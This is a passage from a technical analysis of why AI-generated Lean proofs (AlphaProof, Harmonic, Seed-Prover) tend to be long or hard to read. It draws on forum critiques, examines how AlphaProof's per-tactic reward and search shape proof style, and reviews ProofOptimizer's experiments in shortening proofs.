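The most developed criticism of machine-written Lean came from Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who also writes tactics for Lean. In a talk on 27 April 2025, *Proofs and the tools they use* (Macbeth, 2025), she showed AI-generated proofs from recent papers next to her own versions. She didn't name the systems because she was quoting them mostly to criticise. Her target probably wasn't AlphaProof, because its paper came out seven months later and none of her examples came from the 2024 IMO.

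Her first complaint was that much of the AI-generated text was irrelevant. The systems spelled out steps that `linarith` or `simp` could have handled alone. One example was a problem from a 1987 American competition, which asks about whole numbers x and y satisfying

y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517.

Macbeth's cleaned-up proof has a short plan. The equation implies that y² ≤ 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and the computer can check each case.

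But she argued that deleting the clutter isn't enough, because even tidy proofs differ in how much they help a reader. Her best example is Problem 6 from the 1983 IMO. It asks for a proof that, if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

Next to an AI system's proof, Macbeth put an alternative that begins with this expression:

(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)².

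Each side of a triangle is shorter than the other two put together, so all the brackets that aren't squared are positive. The squares can't be negative, so the whole expression can't be negative either. Expanding it and halving the result gives the left-hand side of the inequality. For a triangle with sides 2, 3 and 4, the three terms are 12, 5 and 15, which add up to 32, and the left-hand side is 16.

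Finding the expression is hard, but once it is written down, a reader can see that it isn't negative and leave the expansion to the computer. Macbeth described this style as a few steps, each a call to a standard algorithm with a precise scope, so the reader knows what each call is supposed to do even though the computation may be heavy. She said such proofs are "hard to write but easy to read", and that she hadn't seen many AI-generated ones. One possible reason she gave is that human authors rarely write this way either.

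AlphaProof's proof of the 2020 IMO inequality is just as short as Macbeth's, but its `nlinarith` call hides the kind of combination that Macbeth's proof writes out. A reader who compared only their lengths could easily rate the two styles as equal.

Macbeth found clutter in proofs from systems she did not name, which often used too little of what their tactics could do, whereas AlphaProof sometimes packed half a proof into one call. Both habits make a proof harder to follow, and shortening proofs to remove clutter could easily make their steps too dense.

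### The Harmonic proofs

In July 2025 the start-up Harmonic released Lean proofs, written by its system Aristotle, of five problems from that year's IMO. In Meiburg's forum thread about them, Justin Asher complained that every automated prover now seemed to produce "super long solutions". Harmonic's proof of Problem 1 had 96,000 characters, 15 times as many as he had counted in AlphaProof's proof of the previous year's Problem 1. He called AlphaProof's solutions "much more efficient".

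Myers replied that the long proofs "feel a lot more readable than AlphaProof's solutions last year". Asher had pointed to the large number of intermediate claims, but Myers thought these might be a good way to give a proof some structure. His reservation was that Mathlib's style favours many lemmas with short proofs over one lemma with a long proof. Readers can then see a proof's key ideas in the lemmas it uses, so the proof rarely needs internal comments.

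Asher agreed that AlphaProof's work "can be hard to read and debug". Their exchange is the clearest case of experts preferring the longer machine proofs, although neither was comparing two proofs of the same theorem. Myers was unusually well placed to judge because he had marked AlphaProof's solutions and written his own Lean proofs of the same three problems.

Some of the extra length was repetition, though. Asher found a line in Harmonic's code with nearly the same expression written out six times, at about 150 characters each. He also checked an existing collection of formalised IMO solutions, and the longest had 47,000 characters, about half the length of Harmonic's proof of Problem 1. Andy Jiang asked whether people might have chosen to formalise the easier problems. Myers answered that he had written the two longest solutions in Mathlib's archive, for Problems 3 and 5 of the 2024 IMO.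 He said he had set out to formalise that whole paper, so he had little room to choose easier problems. He thought the editing of archive proofs caused a stronger bias.

Much of the thread was about `native_decide`, a tactic used in some of Harmonic's proofs. It runs compiled code and accepts the answer, so the kernel doesn't check that step in the usual way. One call only confirmed that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements. Morrison reviewed the calls and thought they were correct, but shared the general wish not to see the tactic in AI-generated proofs. Myers said that a proof that needs such manual review counts as an informal solution. This criticism is more serious than complaints about style because it concerns whether Lean has fully verified the result.

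### Judgements from 2026

By 2026 Lean users were discussing whole libraries of AI-written code. On 4 February, Buzzard (2026) asked in *sloplib* what would go wrong if AI tools built and maintained a sloppy copy of Mathlib. He expected them to produce proofs "10x as long as they would be if expertly-written", along with unnecessary definitions and lemmas that should never have been separate. Myers suspected that the factor of ten would apply at several levels. If there are ten times too many lemmas and each proof is ten times too long, the total is a hundred times too long. Both men were giving impressions and offered no measurements.

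Bolton Bailey, in the same thread, called excessive length one of the main problems with AI-generated proofs and a source of many others. He said just asking an AI system to turn intermediate claims into separate lemmas often made its code more readable. Splitting up proofs this way is close to the Mathlib preference Myers described, and it can help readers even if the total length hardly changes.

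Buzzard also criticised a lemma from Aristotle about when one polynomial can exceed another. He thought it should follow from the general fact that if one function grows much more slowly than another, it can be the larger of the two only on a bounded set. Aristotle had instead worked through the special case of polynomials in a single proof of about 30 lines. A human contributor had then tried to shorten the proof without, in Buzzard's view, asking whether it used the right argument. The proof wasn't long, and shortening it would not have met his objection, which was to the argument itself.

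Yakov Pechersky hadn't used Aristotle, but thought the comments it left in its code were "very nice". Others disagreed about whether style matters once Lean has accepted a proof. Andrew Yang asked what value there was in a proof that nobody could read or maintain. Buzzard replied that such proofs might be a step towards theorems that people can't prove. Wrenna Robson said the dispute came down to whether you care what comes after the `:=`, the symbol that separates a theorem's statement from its proof, and that she did. By contrast, a mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* had suggested in 2025 that with a Lean proof she would only need to understand the terms in the theorem's statement.

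In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) expects formal mathematics to split into Mathlib, which would remain intelligible, and a growing "Mathslop" of results with correct proofs that no human has ever understood. This is a prediction about the field's future, not a review of particular proofs.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind agent in which a language model plans a proof and can send the gaps to AlphaProof. The agent solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted. The team says several of the proofs involve "sophisticated constructions and the synthesis of distinct mathematical arguments".

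One of those problems asks for an infinite set of whole numbers that is fairly dense, but in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. The agent built the set from widely separated blocks, combining the Chinese remainder theorem with sets that contain no three equally spaced numbers. This is very different from the case-checking in Problem 6. But the team was assessing its own system, and the language model did the planning, so the praise doesn't apply to AlphaProof's unaided proofs. The team also published ordinary-language versions of selected proofs, so most mathematicians don't need to read the Lean.

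### When length became the complaint

The table sorts the main verdicts by the four complaints. A dash means that the reader didn't raise the issue.

| Reader | Proofs | Length | Readability | Idiom | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Doorn, 2024 | AlphaProof | – | criticised | criticised | mixed |
| Lacker, 2024 | AlphaProof | – | – | – | criticised |
| Morrison, 2024 | AlphaProof | – | criticised | criticised | – |
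| Gowers, 2024 | AlphaProof | – | – | – | praised |
| Lemmata, 2025 | AlphaProof | – | criticised | criticised | mixed |
| Asher, 2025 | AlphaProof | praised | criticised | – | – |
| Asher, 2025 | Harmonic | criticised | – | criticised | – |
| Myers, 2025 | Harmonic | – | praised | criticised | – |
| Macbeth, 2025 | Unnamed systems | criticised | criticised | – | – |
| Bailey, 2026 | AI proofs in general | criticised | criticised | – | – |
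| Buzzard, 2026 | AI proofs in general | criticised | criticised | criticised | criticised |

Critics rarely called AlphaProof's proofs bloated, and nobody in Wieser's thread used the word. Adam Topaz came closest when he responded to the pointless steps by asking whether the system should earn extra reward for shorter proofs. Andy Jiang mentioned the length of the Problem 6 solution, but only as a sign of how large the search must have been. Lemmata and Epoch AI called the case analysis in that solution lengthy, but they disliked the kind of argument, not its length. Lemmata guessed that AlphaProof found short proofs more easily, and warned that compactness can make a proof harder to understand.

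Complaints about overall length became common in 2025, with later systems, but the worry is older. Macbeth quoted the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who in 2023 had described a nightmare in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines that no human can understand.

These opinions come from about a dozen people, most of whom chose to post on a forum for Lean enthusiasts. Van Doorn said he had read only the first few lines, and the assessment in Lemmata relied partly on the English comments people had added to the proof of Problem 6. Google DeepMind chose the Gowers quotation for its own announcement. Macbeth compared proofs of the same problems, but she chose the examples and wrote the alternatives herself. Every reader knew that a machine had written the proofs, and nobody gave them unlabelled human and machine proofs of the same theorem and asked which they could follow.

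## What the training objectives reward and ignore

In Wieser's forum thread, Adam Topaz asked about rewarding shorter proofs, and Kevin Lacker replied that everyone would have to wait for the technical details. The main AlphaProof paper later showed that training did penalise length. The penalty counts tactics rather than characters, and only the tactics on a proof's longest branch. It also affects the network indirectly, through a search that stops at the first proof it finds.

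### The price of a tactic

AlphaProof learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Hubert and colleagues set the reward at −1 for each tactic, "to incentivize the discovery of the shortest proof". The return from a goal is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof, so a proof with seven tactics in a row has a return of −7. The version that competed at the 2024 IMO used a similar method, so its proofs were presumably found using the same reward.

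When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, AlphaProof's return depends only on the subgoal with the longest proof. Suppose a proof begins by splitting the goal in two and needs five more tactics for each half. It has 11 tactics, but its longest branch has six, counting the split, so its return is −6. An unbranched seven-tactic proof has a return of −7, so AlphaProof's training favours the 11-tactic proof.

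A proof can have far more tactics than its return reflects. If every tactic in the first nine levels splits its goal in two and every tactic in the tenth closes its goal, the proof has 1,023 tactics but a return of −10. An unbranched proof of 11 tactics would have a worse return, −11.

Hubert and colleagues call adding up the branches "a natural alternative", but they wanted to encourage AlphaProof to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. A split into two five-tactic branches and a split into branches of two and eight tactics both give 11-tactic proofs, counting the tactic that makes the split, so a sum would treat them alike. AlphaProof's rule counts only the splitting tactic and the longest branch, so the even split scores −6 and the uneven one −9.

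This makes sense if the aim is to find proofs, because depth makes a search hard. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022), which presents an earlier step-by-step prover from Meta, notes that the number of goals grows exponentially with distance from the starting point. If a search considers six tactics at every goal, there are about 60 million sequences of ten tactics, but only 15,552 across two separate branches of five tactics (7,776 each). The longest branch is therefore a reasonable guide to how hard a proof is to find, but a poor guide to how much there is to read.

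Extra tactics on a proof's shorter branches don't affect the return of the whole proof. If one branch needs ten tactics and another needs three, AlphaProof could add seven useless tactics to the second without changing the return. Training still puts some pressure on each branch to be short, because the network also learns to estimate the return of each subgoal separately, and a useless tactic makes that estimate worse.

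The induction on 12 in the 2024 proof of Problem 2 adds two useless tactics but lowers the reward by only one point. The `induction` tactic adds one step to the longest branch. The trivial inductive step needs its own tactic, but that tactic is on a short branch, so it doesn't affect the reward.

### Long tactics cost the same as short ones

Each tactic lowers the reward by one point, whether it has five characters or 250. Of the three proofs of a ≤ c + 1 at the start of this reference, the one that names the intermediate claim has two tactics and scores −2, while the nested and `omega` versions each score −1. The version with the pointless case split, `by_cases h : a = 7 <;> omega`, also scores −1 if AlphaProof submits the whole line as one tactic. The version that is easiest to read therefore gets the lowest reward of the four.

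Some features of the published proofs fit this incentive. If each outermost tactic was one step of the search, as the format suggests, the proof for the 2020 IMO inequality scores −2, Putnam 2000 A1 scores −8, and Putnam 2018 B5 scores −14. Calls nested inside another tactic's arguments, such as the `linarith` calls in the inequality proof, don't lower the score. The proof of 2002 A2 writes out the same sum ten times, which doesn't lower its score either, whereas naming the sum would probably have required one more tactic.

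Packing more of an argument into one tactic can therefore improve the score, and naming an intermediate claim often worsens it. This could explain the dense steps in AlphaProof's proofs. But the six proofs are a small, hand-picked sample, and Mathlib contains a lot of compressed code, so AlphaProof could also have learned the style from human examples.

The supplement by Hubert and colleagues lists a size of 64 tokens for the part of the network that writes tactics during its training on Mathlib. (These tokens are pieces of text in the model's vocabulary, not the names and symbols that *ProofOptimizer* counts.) If the same limit applied during the search, it would cap the length of a tactic. The longest tactics in the supplement have roughly 250 characters, or about four characters per token at that limit, which is plausible. Below the cap, training would still not penalize extra characters.

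AlphaProof also stops any tactic that runs for too long, which should discourage the heaviest calls to tools such as `nlinarith`. But the team also compiled tactics that AlphaProof used often, including `linarith`, into faster code. Some ran six times as fast, so more demanding calls could finish in time.

Character count does matter when several proposed tactics lead to the same Lean state, because the search keeps only one of them, based on a combination of text length and running time. If the network proposed both `omega` and the version with the case split, the search would keep `omega`, assuming it ran at least as fast. The same rule would usually remove a tactic with needless brackets if the network had also proposed a clean copy. But the search can only compare tactics the network has proposed, and there are usually very few.

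### Six tactics at a time

At each new goal, the network proposes six tactics. Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the search merges any that have the same effect. The network can propose six more if the search keeps returning to the same goal, but this is rare because, under the published formula and the settings in the supplement, the second batch comes only after about 2,150 visits. In the main training phase, a search starts with a budget of 250 simulations, each of which follows one path through the tree and tries to extend it. The budget rises by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000.

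For most goals, AlphaProof chooses from at most six tactics. If the short, obvious one isn't among them, the search has to use another.

To choose which tactic to explore, the search converts the estimated number of remaining tactics, n, into a score of 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. A tactic that finishes the proof immediately scores 1, and each extra tactic on the longest branch lowers the score by 1%. In the branch example, the 11-tactic proof scores 0.951 and the seven-tactic proof scores 0.941.

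The search applies a much bigger penalty than this to tactics it hasn't tried. It scores an untried tactic as if it would leave 32 more steps than the network's estimate for the current goal. Suppose the network estimates that a goal needs ten tactics, and the search tries a pointless induction first, leaving five other tactics untried. The proof now needs 11 tactics, for a score of 0.904. Each of the five untried tactics scores 0.662, as if the proof needed 42.

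The search also adds a bonus for tactics it has rarely tried, and this bonus grows with the number of visits. Using the supplement's settings, I calculate that the bonus needs more than 80 visits to make up the difference, about a third of the starting budget, assuming the estimates don't change in the meantime. If the search completes the proof before then, the induction stays in the proof.

In a real search the estimates do change, so a tactic that leads to a dead end should soon lose its advantage. But a harmless detour leaves the original problem just as solvable as before, so little causes the search to abandon it.

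The search also barely penalizes strange tactics once the network has proposed them. The bonus depends on the probability the network assigned to each tactic, but a temperature setting nearly erases the differences. At the published temperature of 200, a tactic with a one-in-a-million probability keeps 93% of the weight it would have at a probability of 1. Conventional tactics are more likely to be among the six proposals, but after that the bonus favors them only slightly over tactics like `congr 26`.

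The limited search budget does create some pressure towards short proofs, because the tactics in every branch count against it. Each simulation expands at most one new goal, so the search needs at least 11 expansions to find the 11-tactic proof and at least seven to find the other. Training uses only successful attempts, so proofs too long to find within the budget never become examples. This pressure works against the incentive to branch freely, but Hubert and colleagues don't measure which effect is larger.

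### Learning from the first proof

Hubert and colleagues train AlphaProof's policy, the part of the network that proposes tactics, to imitate successful proofs. For each goal in a proof, training makes the policy more likely to propose the tactic that AlphaProof applied to it. The method as published gives no extra weight to tactics from shorter proofs. If Lean accepts a proof that contains a useless step, the policy learns to imitate that step too.

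The −1 rewards directly affect only the part of the network that estimates how many tactics remain. In training, errors in this estimate have a weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for errors in the policy. The two kinds of error are on different scales, so the ratio doesn't measure the estimate's influence. The policy learns about length only because the estimates guide the search and so affect which proofs it finds.

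The search stops at the first complete proof and doesn't look for another to compare with it. A person who golfs a proof, by contrast, starts with one that works and shortens it.

AlphaProof could still find a better proof on a later attempt at the same problem. The program that assigns problems gives a weight of 1 to problems it classes as interesting, which are mostly new problems and ones AlphaProof solves only some of the time. Problems that AlphaProof consistently fails to solve get 0.1. A problem that AlphaProof has proved 12 times in a row gets 0.001, so it is a thousand times less likely to come up than a typical interesting problem. AlphaProof never returns to a statement it has disproved.

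AlphaProof rarely returns to a problem it has mastered. This sensibly leaves computing time for problems the network can still learn from, but it also limits the chance of finding shorter proofs of mastered problems. The 12 successes needed for mastery offer some variety, since the network improves between attempts, but the published method has no rule for keeping only the shortest proof, so all 12 can become training examples.

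Proofs of the hardest problems are even less likely to improve. For these problems, AlphaProof trains on variants of the target problem, as it did for the 2024 IMO. Once it proves the original, the system stops assigning that problem and its variants, and the procedure has no step for finding a tidier proof.

### How much human Lean the network saw

Mathlib supplies 10% of AlphaProof's training data, and the other 90% consists of AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs. The Mathlib data should pull AlphaProof towards human style, and this effect isn't negligible. With the batch size and number of steps in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, the network would train on each of the roughly 300,000 human examples about 1,400 times on average during the main phase.

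The Mathlib examples were nearly all the human-written Lean that AlphaProof saw. The team removed Lean code from the 300 billion tokens of text and code used in the first stage of training so that the model wouldn't see solutions to its test problems. The Mathlib examples contain only about 5 million tokens of tactics. The store of AlphaProof's own recent work holds 60 million pairs of goals and tactics, 200 times as many as the human set.

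In the special training for hard problems, 25% of the samples come from either Mathlib or AlphaProof's main training phase. Hubert and colleagues don't say how the two are divided, so it's unclear whether the human share is higher here.

The Mathlib examples show which tactic an expert used for a given goal, but they don't include the comments, layout or surrounding lemmas that help people follow a proof. A prover that imitated them perfectly could therefore still write proofs that are hard to read. I infer that the 10% share did little to keep AlphaProof's style human, but nobody has published a comparison with a different percentage.

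The 2000 A1 proof leaves the names `w` and `left` unexplained because the network doesn't need the explanation. Hubert and colleagues explain that the network receives the current tactic state, which is the list of known facts and remaining goals that Lean displays. This list gives the full meanings of `w` and `left`, which a reader of the printed proof doesn't have, so the network gains nothing by choosing better names or restating a fact.

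### Other ways to score a proof

AlphaProof's training penalizes each tactic, which makes it an exception to *ProofOptimizer*'s claim that correctness is the only reward in the training of neural provers. The claim is closer to the truth for the examples used to train AlphaProof's policy, since any successful proof can become one, however long it is.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a whole-proof prover, was trained with a reward that depends only on correctness, so a ten-line proof and a thousand-line proof receive the same reward if Lean accepts both.

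The prover that Lample and colleagues describe instead scores each goal by the probability of solving it. A solved goal has a value of 1, a goal that the system can't make progress on has a value of 0, and a network estimates the values of other goals. When a tactic creates several subgoals, the search multiplies their values, assuming for simplicity that the chances of solving them are independent.

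Proof length doesn't affect this calculation. In the induction on 12, if the original goal has a 60% chance of success, so does the base case, and the inductive step is almost certain to succeed. The product is still about 60%, so the unnecessary induction isn't penalized, whereas in AlphaProof it is penalized by one tactic. But multiplication also penalizes splits that might score well in AlphaProof. Two subgoals with an 80% chance each have a combined value of 64%, while AlphaProof would count only the one with more steps left.

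Andy Jiang worried in Wieser's thread that a probability of success would become "a worthless signal" near the end of a proof, when almost any reasonable step leads to success. Jason Rute answered that the policy would still suggest sensible tactics, and that a serious mistake would still lower the estimate. Both of Rute's points are fair, but neither effect would steer the search away from a step that is merely useless.

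Rute also listed some scores that AlphaProof might have used. One was the remaining length of the proof, which AlphaProof did turn out to use. Another was the log probability of the proof so far. Every extra tactic would lower that score, and an unlikely tactic would lower it more than a common one. Such a score would penalise odd syntax as well as length, but only if the network assigned that syntax a low probability. A network trained mostly on its own proofs might assign a high probability to the odd syntax it often uses.

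A developer can also control length by choosing which proofs to train on. In expert iteration, a system repeatedly trains on the proofs it has found. Stanislas Polu, who helped develop an early neural prover, said in comments quoted by Jiang that the only way to favour shorter proofs in this method is to replace the best proof in the training set whenever the system finds a better one. He thought a search like AlphaProof's might offer a more direct way to teach the network preferences such as "shortness or CPU complexity".

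AlphaProof does use its search in that way, but it doesn't appear to also replace long proofs with shorter ones. A system could combine the two methods by keeping AlphaProof's penalty per tactic, searching again after its first success, and training only on the best result. This would take extra computing time on problems the system had already solved.

### Why pointless steps survive

The nonsense steps in the 2024 proofs reminded Lacker of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo would make random-looking moves when it was far ahead, because winning by one point counted as much as winning by 20. Lacker thought pointless steps might similarly make no difference to AlphaProof.

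A forum user named Jacob added that Leela, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, once had a similar problem. He believed its developers largely fixed it, partly by having the network predict how many moves were left in the game. AlphaProof's network already makes the equivalent prediction. Lacker's comparison therefore needs adjusting, because AlphaProof is penalized for wasted tactics on the longest branch. However, the penalty is only 1% per tactic, and the search may finish before it tries anything better.

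The comparison with AlphaGo works much better for steps on shorter branches and clutter inside a tactic, because neither affects the return of the whole proof. Pointless case splits can involve both, since the impossible case often closes in one step on its own branch.

The training figures support Kim Morrison's view that AlphaProof's odd syntax came from playing against Lean. Forum user Utensil Song guessed that AlphaProof could choose from all legal Lean syntax, and that strange combinations arose almost token by token. This guess was largely right, because the network writes each tactic as free text and Lean accepts anything that works.

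Self-training can also reinforce odd expressions that first appeared by chance. Once a successful proof contains one, the network becomes more likely to write it again, which can lead to more successful proofs that contain it. The variable name `and` may well be an example, because a system that picked names at random would be very unlikely to use it in four out of six proofs.

Morrison's account explains strange syntax better than it explains redundant steps. A system that had never seen human Lean could still learn to write short, direct proofs if its training rewarded them strongly enough.

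Language models sometimes give better answers when they produce extra text first, even if that text is meaningless, because each additional token gives them more computation before the answer. Joseph Myers wondered whether AlphaProof's useless steps had the same effect. If so, he said, they might show where the system predicted it would need more computation.

The design that Hubert and colleagues describe makes it unlikely that AlphaProof benefits from the extra computation involved in writing a whole useless tactic. A chatbot can use everything it has already written to produce later text, but AlphaProof's network starts again from the current tactic state for every new tactic. If a useless tactic leaves the state unchanged, the network receives the same input as before, with no record of the extra computation.

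Within a single tactic, though, the idea could still work, because the network writes a tactic piece by piece and can use the earlier pieces when it chooses the later ones. The stray symbols in `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))` could in principle give it a little more computation before it writes `-a`, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

A useless tactic might help the search rather than the network. The network normally proposes only six tactics for a goal, and it proposes a second batch after about 2,150 visits. But a harmless induction creates a new goal that is essentially the same, and the network proposes six more tactics for it. One extra step therefore gives the search a second chance at finding a good tactic, for a penalty of 1%. I inferred this from the settings, and Hubert and colleagues don't discuss it. If it is right, a pointless step can be useful, as Myers said, but not through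 the mechanism Myers proposed.

### Drift and pressure

These explanations lead to different predictions because they differ on how the strange features affect the score. Some features may have no effect. Training then applies no pressure to remove or exaggerate them, so they drift, and the result depends on accidents and habits. Other features improve the score, so training pushes them as far as it can.

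The table applies this distinction to AlphaProof's return.

| Feature | Effect on the return | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tactic on the longest branch | Costs 1 | Some pressure to remove it |
| Extra tactic on a shorter branch | None for the whole proof | Mostly drift |
| Separate tactic to name a claim | Usually costs 1 | Pressure towards fewer names |
| Several steps packed into one tactic | Saves 1 or more | Pressure towards dense steps |
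| Odd variable name | None | Drift |
| Needless brackets | None | Drift, limited by the rule for merging tactics |

If a feature of AlphaProof's proofs arose by chance rather than because training rewarded it, two copies trained separately should often develop different versions of it. For example, one might name its variables `and` while the other uses another word. A small penalty on the feature during training should also remove it without reducing the number of problems solved.

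If training has encouraged a feature of AlphaProof's proofs, separately trained copies should develop it in the same direction, and it should become stronger as training continues. Banning the feature should also make AlphaProof worse at finding proofs, or at least slower. A ban on dense `nlinarith` calls, for example, should hurt performance more than a ban on `and` as a variable name.

Under both Myers's conjecture and the version about extra proposals, banning useless steps would hurt performance, and such steps would appear more often where the next useful tactic is hard to find. If the steps are just leftovers from the search, a ban should do no harm and there should be no such pattern. Hubert and colleagues published solve rates and search effort at several stages of training. Counting redundant and dense steps in the proofs from the same stages would be a good start on testing these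 predictions.

Training could put the opposite pressure on whole-proof provers, pushing them toward longer proofs. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model can prove an inequality either with one difficult tactic call that works 30% of the time, or by splitting the argument into three easier claims that each have a 90% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the longer proof works about 73% of the time. A reward based only on correctness would then teach the model to write the longer proof, even though the reward doesn't depend on length. AlphaProof gains less from splitting steps this way, because Lean checks each tactic during the search and a failed call doesn't ruin the rest of the proof.

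We can't tell from a correctness-only reward whether proofs are long because nothing discourages length or because the extra steps help the model succeed. Repeated expressions and unused facts look like the first case, and a mild length penalty should remove them with little effect on the solve rate. Small intermediate claims may help the model succeed, in which case the same penalty would lower its solve rate. *ProofOptimizer* avoids this trade-off by shortening proofs after a prover has found them.

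## How long later provers' proofs are, and experiments in shortening them

Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was one of the provers whose proofs drew the complaints about length in 2025. Its developers released Lean proofs of four problems from that year's IMO. The proof of Problem 1 is 4,357 lines long, and *ProofOptimizer* reports that it has 16 times as many characters as the informal proof.

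### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Human formalisations often have de Bruijn factors near four, and even Wiedijk's example with a factor of 8.8 is well below Seed-Prover's 16. But the comparison is rough, because Wiedijk compresses the formal and informal texts before dividing their sizes, while the Seed-Prover figure uses raw character counts. Repetitive text compresses well, so if Seed-Prover's proof is repetitive, its ratio would be lower under Wiedijk's method.

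The four Seed-Prover proofs range from 8,658 tokens for Problem 5 to 36,478 for Problem 1. Together, the files contain 234 theorems, most of them intermediate results, and the average theorem has a proof of 387 tokens. In the human-written libraries that Asher and Pellegrino examined, the median proof has 10 to 17 tokens. The gap is probably too large to be explained by a few very long proofs raising the average.

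Goedel-Prover-V2, an open-source prover, gives a broader sample. The ProofOptimizer paper uses the shortest accepted proof from Goedel-Prover-V2 for each of 194 problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school competition problems, and 75 in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems. The median length was 167 tokens on miniF2F and 1,179 on PutnamBench.

Justin Asher reported in Meiburg's thread that Harmonic's proof of Problem 5 from the 2025 IMO has 98,000 characters, slightly more than its proof of Problem 1. Both are about twice as long as the longest human solution he found.

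Proofs from 2026 are still long. In *Proof-Refactor*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro prove PutnamBench problems inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 96 proofs they selected have a median length of about 160 lines. They also worked on 12 proofs that the company Axiom produced for 2025 Putnam problems. Based on the reported word counts, these average roughly 7,500 words per file.

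| System | Problems | Length |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | IMO 2024, Problem 1 | 6,400 characters |
| AlphaProof | Five Putnam problems | 1,450 to 3,250 characters |
| Harmonic | IMO 2025, Problems 1 and 5 | 96,000 and 98,000 characters |
| Seed-Prover | IMO 2025, four problems | 8,658 to 36,478 tokens |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 194 from miniF2F | Median 167 tokens |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 75 from PutnamBench | Median 1,179 tokens |
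| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96 from PutnamBench | Median about 160 lines |

### Why the counts are hard to compare

None of these figures compares a machine proof with a human Lean proof of the same problem, so a proof may be long just because the problem is hard. But Seed-Prover's proof of Problem 1 is about four times as long as its proof of Problem 5, while Harmonic's proofs of the same two are almost equal in length, so the choice of argument or the way each system writes must matter too.

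Proofs also get longer when Mathlib lacks lemmas they need. Joseph Myers expected that anyone formalising Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO by hand would add lemmas about proper divisors to Mathlib, and that Problem 1 would lead to new lemmas about lines described by coordinates. Harmonic's system had to prove any such facts inside its solutions.

How much longer one proof is than another can depend on the unit of measurement. AlphaProof's `(by(((fun_prop))))` has 18 characters, compared with 11 for the clean version, `by fun_prop`. In tokens the difference is ten to two, because each bracket counts separately. A line count would ignore the brackets, and would also treat Harmonic's line of six repeated expressions, with some 900 characters, as equal to a line containing only `omega`.

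Taking the shortest of many Goedel-Prover-V2 proofs also makes that system look more concise than it usually is. Fu and colleagues mostly chose proofs of 50 to 500 lines, so their median isn't typical of everything the model wrote. Asher's post calls the 6,400-character AlphaProof text an "informal proof". This is probably a slip, since AlphaProof writes Lean, but it leaves some doubt about what he counted.

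### Training without human examples

A model could learn to shorten proofs from many pairs of long and short proofs of the same theorem. Few such pairs exist, so ProofOptimizer had the model produce its own.

The team first needed a supply of long proofs. They trained a model to turn written solutions of competition problems into Lean outlines, usually with two to ten intermediate claims whose proofs were left blank. Each blank became a separate theorem, for a total of 518,000. The team removed those that a fixed list of automated tactics could prove, which left 307,000, and Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 145,000 of these. Half of its proofs were longer than 204 tokens.

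ProofOptimizer, a language model with 7 billion parameters, learned to shorten them by expert iteration:

1. The model writes four new versions of each proof.
2. Lean checks them, and the shortest correct version becomes the current proof.
3. If that version is at least 20% shorter, the pair goes into the training set. A 200-token proof, for example, has to shrink to 160 tokens or fewer.
4. The model trains on the pairs and starts again from the shortened proofs.

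After the first round, the training set also pairs each original proof with its latest version, so that the model trains on larger cuts than it could make in one step. The team ran three rounds.

They trained a second version by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the fraction of the proof that it removes. Shortening a proof from 200 tokens to 150 gives a reward of 0.25. The reward is zero if Lean rejects the new proof or if the new proof is longer than the original.

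Neither version trained on human-written examples of proof simplification, but the underlying model had trained on Lean code from GitHub, which included many human-written proofs. The published simplification prompt calls for a proof that is "shorter and more readable", but only length and correctness affect the training.

### How far the proofs shrank

To shorten a new proof, the system first runs a simple program that deletes tactics with no effect on the proof state. The model then writes many alternatives, keeps the shortest one that Lean accepts, and starts the next round from it. The first six rounds used 64 attempts per proof and the last two used 1,024 each, for a total of 2,432.

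| Stage | miniF2F, average tokens | PutnamBench, average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 334 | 1,468 |
| Useless tactics deleted | 302 | 1,359 |
| After one round | 144 | 1,123 |
| After six rounds | 104 | 969 |
| After eight rounds | 75 | 811 |

*ProofOptimizer* reports that proofs became shorter by an average of 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench. These averages weight every proof equally, so a 20-token proof counts as much as a 2,000-token one. The proofs' total length fell by less, about 78% and 45%, because long proofs were harder to shorten. In a test with 64 attempts per proof, Lean accepted 63% of the rewritten miniF2F proofs and 27% of the PutnamBench ones.

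The special training clearly helped. With 32 attempts per proof, the expert-iteration version cut the length of miniF2F proofs by 72% and PutnamBench proofs by 26%, not counting the deletion of useless tactics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's much larger general model, cut them by 57% and 18%. The reinforcement-learning version did better with only one attempt, but its attempts were so similar that making more of them added little.

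The team also used Goedel-Prover-V2 to repair rewrites that Lean had rejected. It fixed 62% of the miniF2F failures, but the repaired proofs were often longer than the originals. Even after the deletion program had run on them, fewer than 5% were shorter than the best version ProofOptimizer had already found.

Seed-Prover's IMO proofs were too long to process whole, so the team shortened each of the 234 theorems separately.

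| IMO 2025 | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction | Speed-up in checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 44% | 1.02× |
| Problem 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 52% | 1.02× |
| Problem 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50% | 1.25× |
| Problem 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 54% | 1.81× |

These reductions took about 3,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor for each problem, and the proofs remained long. If the proof of Problem 1 shrank by the same proportion in characters as in tokens, it would still be about nine times as long as the informal version.

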